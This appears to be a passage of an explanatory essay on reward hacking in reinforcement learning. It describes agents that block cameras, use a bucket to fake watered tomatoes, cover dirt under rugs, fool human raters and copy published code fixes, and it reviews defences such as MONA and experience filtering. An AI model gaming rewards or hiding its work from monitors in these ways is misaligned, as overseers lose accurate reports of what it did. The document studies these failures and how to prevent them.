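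The fine can deter covering only if the inspector looks under rugs. Otherwise, covering still totals −45, however large the fine is. The robot also learns slowly when inspections are rare. If one shift in twenty is inspected, it has about an even chance of working 13 shifts without an inspection, and blinding itself earns full reward in each.

The proposal by Amodei and colleagues has an advantage over this fine because the thorough evaluation is the only true reward. If the robot earned nothing from its camera count and lost F points for each mess an inspector found, blinding itself and covering messes would both average −10pF, while cleaning would earn 0. Cleaning would then score higher than either at any inspection rate above zero, although the robot might take a long time to learn this.

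### Taking away the benefit of planning ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training method for cases in which no inspector can recognise bad work. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions to exploit the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", ignores what follows. It trains the system to choose the action a with the highest

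r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a simulated world based on a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can instead block the camera's line of sight with one box and then push both into the hole.

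Each box earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Even an agent that needed all 50 steps for the trick would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, more than any agent can earn without the trick. Under the designers' intended reward, the second box subtracts a point.

The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended. They then varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead that counted in training. The agent didn't learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but it did with a long one. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be.

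Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in the same world, with ten trials of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the released data. With ordinary training, the networks blocked the camera 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.0 and 99.9 percent with MONA. When MONA training started with a network that always blocked the camera, the network learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one trained from scratch.

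These results depend on an overseer that already knows how to do the task. Heath replaced this overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended or hacked behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

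MONA also doesn't help with tricks that take a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues state, and the cleaning robot has two of these. In the invented office, switching off the camera immediately raises the reward from −10 to 0, and covering a mess raises it to −9, while the first step of cleaning leaves it at −10. A robot that looked only one step ahead would therefore prefer either trick to cleaning unless the overseer's approval made up the difference. The overseer would have to recognise both tricks as bad, and give cleaning over 10 points more approval than blinding and over 1 point more than covering.

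The overseer also has to judge actions without using their results. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Hacking returned when the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from those summaries. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also reduce performance, because it discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They didn't recommend it for 2025 systems.

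### Filtering what the robot learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply an idea close to model lookahead to the learning process. They trace it to current utility optimisation, in which a system judges possible changes to itself by its current values. Their method checks whether learning from a new experience would lead to behaviour that the system currently considers worse.

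The system first learns to estimate rewards from experiences that contain no hacking. Later, when a reward differs enough from its estimate, it trains two trial copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its current estimates. It keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. If each score is within ε of the true value, an experience it keeps can lower the copy's true performance by at most 2ε.

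Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, four in grid worlds and three with simulated robot bodies, using ten random seeds for each. The method performed about as well as training directly on the true reward, while ordinary training led to hacking. On the robot-body tasks, training with the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

In one grid world, the agent is meant to move a box upwards but can earn 5 extra points by pressing a cell at the bottom. After 300 steps of preliminary training in a version without the bonus, the agent avoided exploiting it on all ten seeds, but the method did no better than ordinary learning when there was no preliminary training.

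The filter may contribute less than these results suggest. Opryshko and colleagues also trained systems on the initial reward estimates without updating them or filtering anything. These systems matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. However, performance collapsed without the filter in a task where a supervisor was sometimes absent.

The test closest to a robot blinding itself involves an agent that waters tomatoes. If the agent uses a bucket, every square looks to it like a watered tomato. The method prevented this only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. A cleaning robot would need a model that kept track of messes after its camera went dark.

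A robot that covers messes could get past the filter even if its camera works. Opryshko and colleagues warn that the method may accept harmful experiences if the system's estimates already assign high value to the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game, for example, a system that had learned to value the targets would accept circling. A cleaning robot that had learned to value a floor with no visible messes would score a floor with messes hidden under rugs as highly as a clean one.

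## Testing the robot: later experiments and retellings

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of reward hacking by asking for experiments. Most earlier work on the problem was theoretical, and they wanted simulated worlds where reward hacking would occur and researchers could test solutions. They suggested starting from the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent change what it observes.

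### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) placed the box between an agent and the world. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is a program the agent chooses. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

A reinforcement learning agent would reprogram the box to show it the maximum reward, which is 1 per step. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

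P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

A cleaning robot that expected half the maximum reward from honest work would stop working honestly by the time it was two-thirds sure of the box. If it expected 90 percent, it might keep working honestly until it was about 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its observations. An agent that seeks knowledge would not, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. A cleaning robot of this kind would not blind itself, but it would have no particular reason to clean. These arguments are theoretical and concern idealised agents that may be impossible to run on any computer.

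Amodei and colleagues noted that a researcher can attach a delusion box to any simulated world. They thought it more valuable to build worlds that naturally allow self-deception, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent could alter the light around it.

### Blinding: the bucket and the tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple world in which an agent can blind itself. A gridworld is a board of cells, like a chessboard, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, as in the later test by Opryshko and colleagues. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

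The bucket works like the camera switch in the invented office, since it gives the maximum reward immediately and for as long as the agent stays there. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. The result therefore describes training that went well by the algorithm's own measure, and doesn't show how often a run misses the bucket.

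Leike and colleagues anticipated the complaint that this test is unfair because an agent that knows only its reward can't tell a bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes. They accepted that the algorithms, which were not designed for this problem, were not to blame for their low hidden scores. But they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective, and an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

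One approach they describe lets an agent learn the reward of situations it is not currently in. For example, a person might tell an office robot that a dark room still contains ten messes. With enough such sources, the robot could detect and discard the false reading from its own camera.

### The same test with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the tomato world as a grid of text characters. Each model chose moves for up to 50 steps, with no training on the task.

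| Model | Observed score (tomatoes look watered) | Hidden score (tomatoes are watered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the prompt contained only the grid, the model's symbol, its four possible moves and its recent history. The researchers left out the tomatoes and the reward to avoid giving away the test. GPT-5-mini reached about a quarter of the maximum on both scores, so it watered poorly and was far from making full use of the bucket. A model that occasionally wandered into the bucket cell without knowing the cell's effect could produce the same gap.

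Çağatan and Zhao used a boat race to test whether missing instructions explained such results. In the race, an agent can collect points by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, and the researchers conclude that the prompt is not the main cause. Still, a gain of 31 points from one instruction is large, and they did not repeat the test in the tomato task.

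The training experiments give better evidence of reward hacking, but not of blinding, because they left out the tomato world to save computing time. Before training, smaller Qwen models scored near the minimum in the boat race. After reinforcement learning, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of observed reward by moving back and forth, but their hidden scores ended near 0.

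### A delusion box that nobody built

A case from the dungeon game NetHack comes closer to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, describes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40 percent success rate by staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then looked different at every step, and when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function registered success.

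The mold was an ordinary part of the game, not something researchers had added to tempt the agent, and earlier algorithms had not found the trick. Unlike the cleaning robot, which only had to close its eyes, this agent had to fight and search before it could distort the reward function's input.

### Covering: the rug in CleaningGridWorld

In October 2026, Osei built CleaningGridWorld, a five-by-five grid with a robot, four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or hide the dirt in its cell under a rug. It carries one load at a time and must take it to the bin before it can pick up another.

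A simple sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered by a rug. Of the 25 cells, one is the bin and four start dirty, so the count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each load delivered to the bin. The sensor counts a rug over dirt the same as an empty floor, but the robot's own input distinguishes the two.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and ended with a reading of 24.0 and no deliveries. The other cleaned as intended and ended with an average reading of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The readings were nearly the same, whereas in the invented office covering earned 55 points more than cleaning. The gap is smaller here because Osei trains the robot on changes in the reading. Each load earns 1 point no matter when it disappears, and a delay reduces the robot's return only because the algorithm gives later rewards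 less weight. Covering is also much easier to discover, since it takes a single action and a delivery takes a long sequence of them.

The baseline robot learned only from these changes and a small bonus for moving towards the next dirt or, when loaded, towards the bin. For the other robot, Osei added a penalty of 1 for each covered cell, and another 1 if the robot was still carrying a load when the episode ended. Training subtracted twice the total penalty from the reward.

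| | Baseline robot | Penalised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest work | None | Half of each training batch |
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Loads delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reported gain in the reading | 2 | 3 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |

Osei also proves that, over any episode in this world,

proxy = true + cost,

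where "proxy" is the total gain in the sensor reading. A delivered load adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A covered cell adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost, and so does a load still in the robot's hands at the end. Dirt that the robot never touches adds nothing to any of them. If a designer stopped every episode before the cost could exceed some number K, the true reward could never fall more than K below the proxy. Osei did not train a robot under such a hard limit.

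### How much the experiment shows

The reported figures don't quite fit the identity. The baseline's final reading of 23 is 3 above the starting value, but Osei reports a gain of 2. A third load, picked up and never delivered, would explain the reading, but then the gain and the cost should both be 3. The penalised robot covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, so it must have been carrying a load at the end, though Osei describes its behaviour as free of abandoned loads.

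The penalty for an abandoned load is weak because it arrives only at step 40, and the algorithm gives each reward 5 percent less weight for every step of delay. If the robot picks up a load 14 or more steps before the end, the penalty of 2 points weighs less than the 1 point the robot earned immediately.

The penalty was also not the only difference between the robots. The penalised robot trained for 300 more episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest deliveries. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the baseline despite the penalty. This suggests that the penalty stopped the covering while the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver. Testing a robot with demonstrations but no penalty would have helped to separate the two effects. Osei reports one final run of each robot on a single layout,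 and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other layouts.

A more basic limitation is that the designer already knew the tricks. Subtracting twice the cost leaves

proxy − 2 × cost = true − cost,

so, apart from the movement bonus, the penalised robot's total reward was its number of deliveries minus its number of tricks. Osei never gave it the true reward as a separate signal, but the penalty supplied the same information. If the robot could also push dirt under a cabinet, where the sensor missed it, the proxy would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0. The identity would fail, and so would the defence.

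### Hiding things from other judges

In 2017, researchers including Christiano and Amodei trained a simulated gripper on the judgements of people who watched short videos. The gripper learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the team solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

*CriticHack* (2026) tests a more general fix for robots that earn reward from images. Some of these robots gained reward by moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, and scored a new image. In one stacking task, success rose from 19 to 82 percent. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed on a drawer task because successful robots also nudged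 the other drawers. For the cleaning robot, the fix would put every rug back in its place before the image was taken, so a mess covered by a moved rug would be visible again. The method needs a simulator during training, but policies trained this way also moved the wrong object less often on a physical robot.

Coding agents, language models that write and repair software, now exploit the tests that supply their reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that fetched a published fix instead of working one out from the bug report. Agents in *Maco-RL* (2026) found fixes in a project's recorded history or copied the missing code from another folder. The researchers removed these sources, and isolated and restored the test files so that an agent could not alter them. A copied fix does repair the program, whereas a cleaning robot that covers a mess leaves it in place, but the agent still earns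 reward without learning to repair the next program.

### How others retell the example

*Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives most of the cleaning robot's tricks to a delivery robot, which could throw all the mail away so that none remains undelivered, or hide so that nobody can give it new tasks. The cleaning robot itself only makes messes in order to clean them. These versions are easy to follow, but none of them involves a sensor, so they leave out the problem that the robot can judge the office only by what it sees. The delivery robot hides to avoid extra work, whereas the original robot hides to keep people from teaching it about new types of mess.

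Dharna and colleagues keep the sensor problem but move the robot into a home. Their robot has to minimise visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. It would be hiding the mess without blinding itself, and the owner would then have to look for the hidden belongings, a harm absent from the rug example.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2016 paper and then lists a robot that "learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task". This is the opposite of blinding, because the robot sets off a sensor instead of stopping it from responding. The same list includes language models that write longer answers because their reward favours length. The description of the robot has no "might" or "could", so a reader could easily think someone had built and observed it.

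### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object to the framework that the robot was used to illustrate. They matched three of the original paper's five problems with real incidents and found that its vocabulary left out much of what had gone wrong.

Raji and Dobbe's example of unsafe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe use the example of Watson, IBM's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented IBM from using patient records, so it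 used medical guidelines and journal articles instead, and the resulting advice was often too general for clinical use.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that accounts of AI safety should cover engineering practice, start from real cases and include the people a system affects. They criticise the assumption that designers mean well and that safety means carrying out their intentions. Discussing side effects, they argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power.

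None of Raji and Dobbe's cases concerns reward hacking, so they don't show that the paper misdescribes it. The gripper, the NetHack agent and the coding agents are recorded examples that fit the 2016 description well, although they come from training and research rather than accidents that hurt the public. Amodei and colleagues also deliberately confined their paper to accidents, but this only partly answers the criticism, because Raji and Dobbe dispute whether the technical part of an accident can be understood separately from the rest.

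Their point about Uber also applies to the inspections meant to deter the cleaning robot from hiding messes. How often inspections happen depends on staffing, cost and habit, none of which appear in the reward function. The ceiling camera that defeats blinding would also film everyone who works in the office, and they may have views about being filmed that the designer never asked for.
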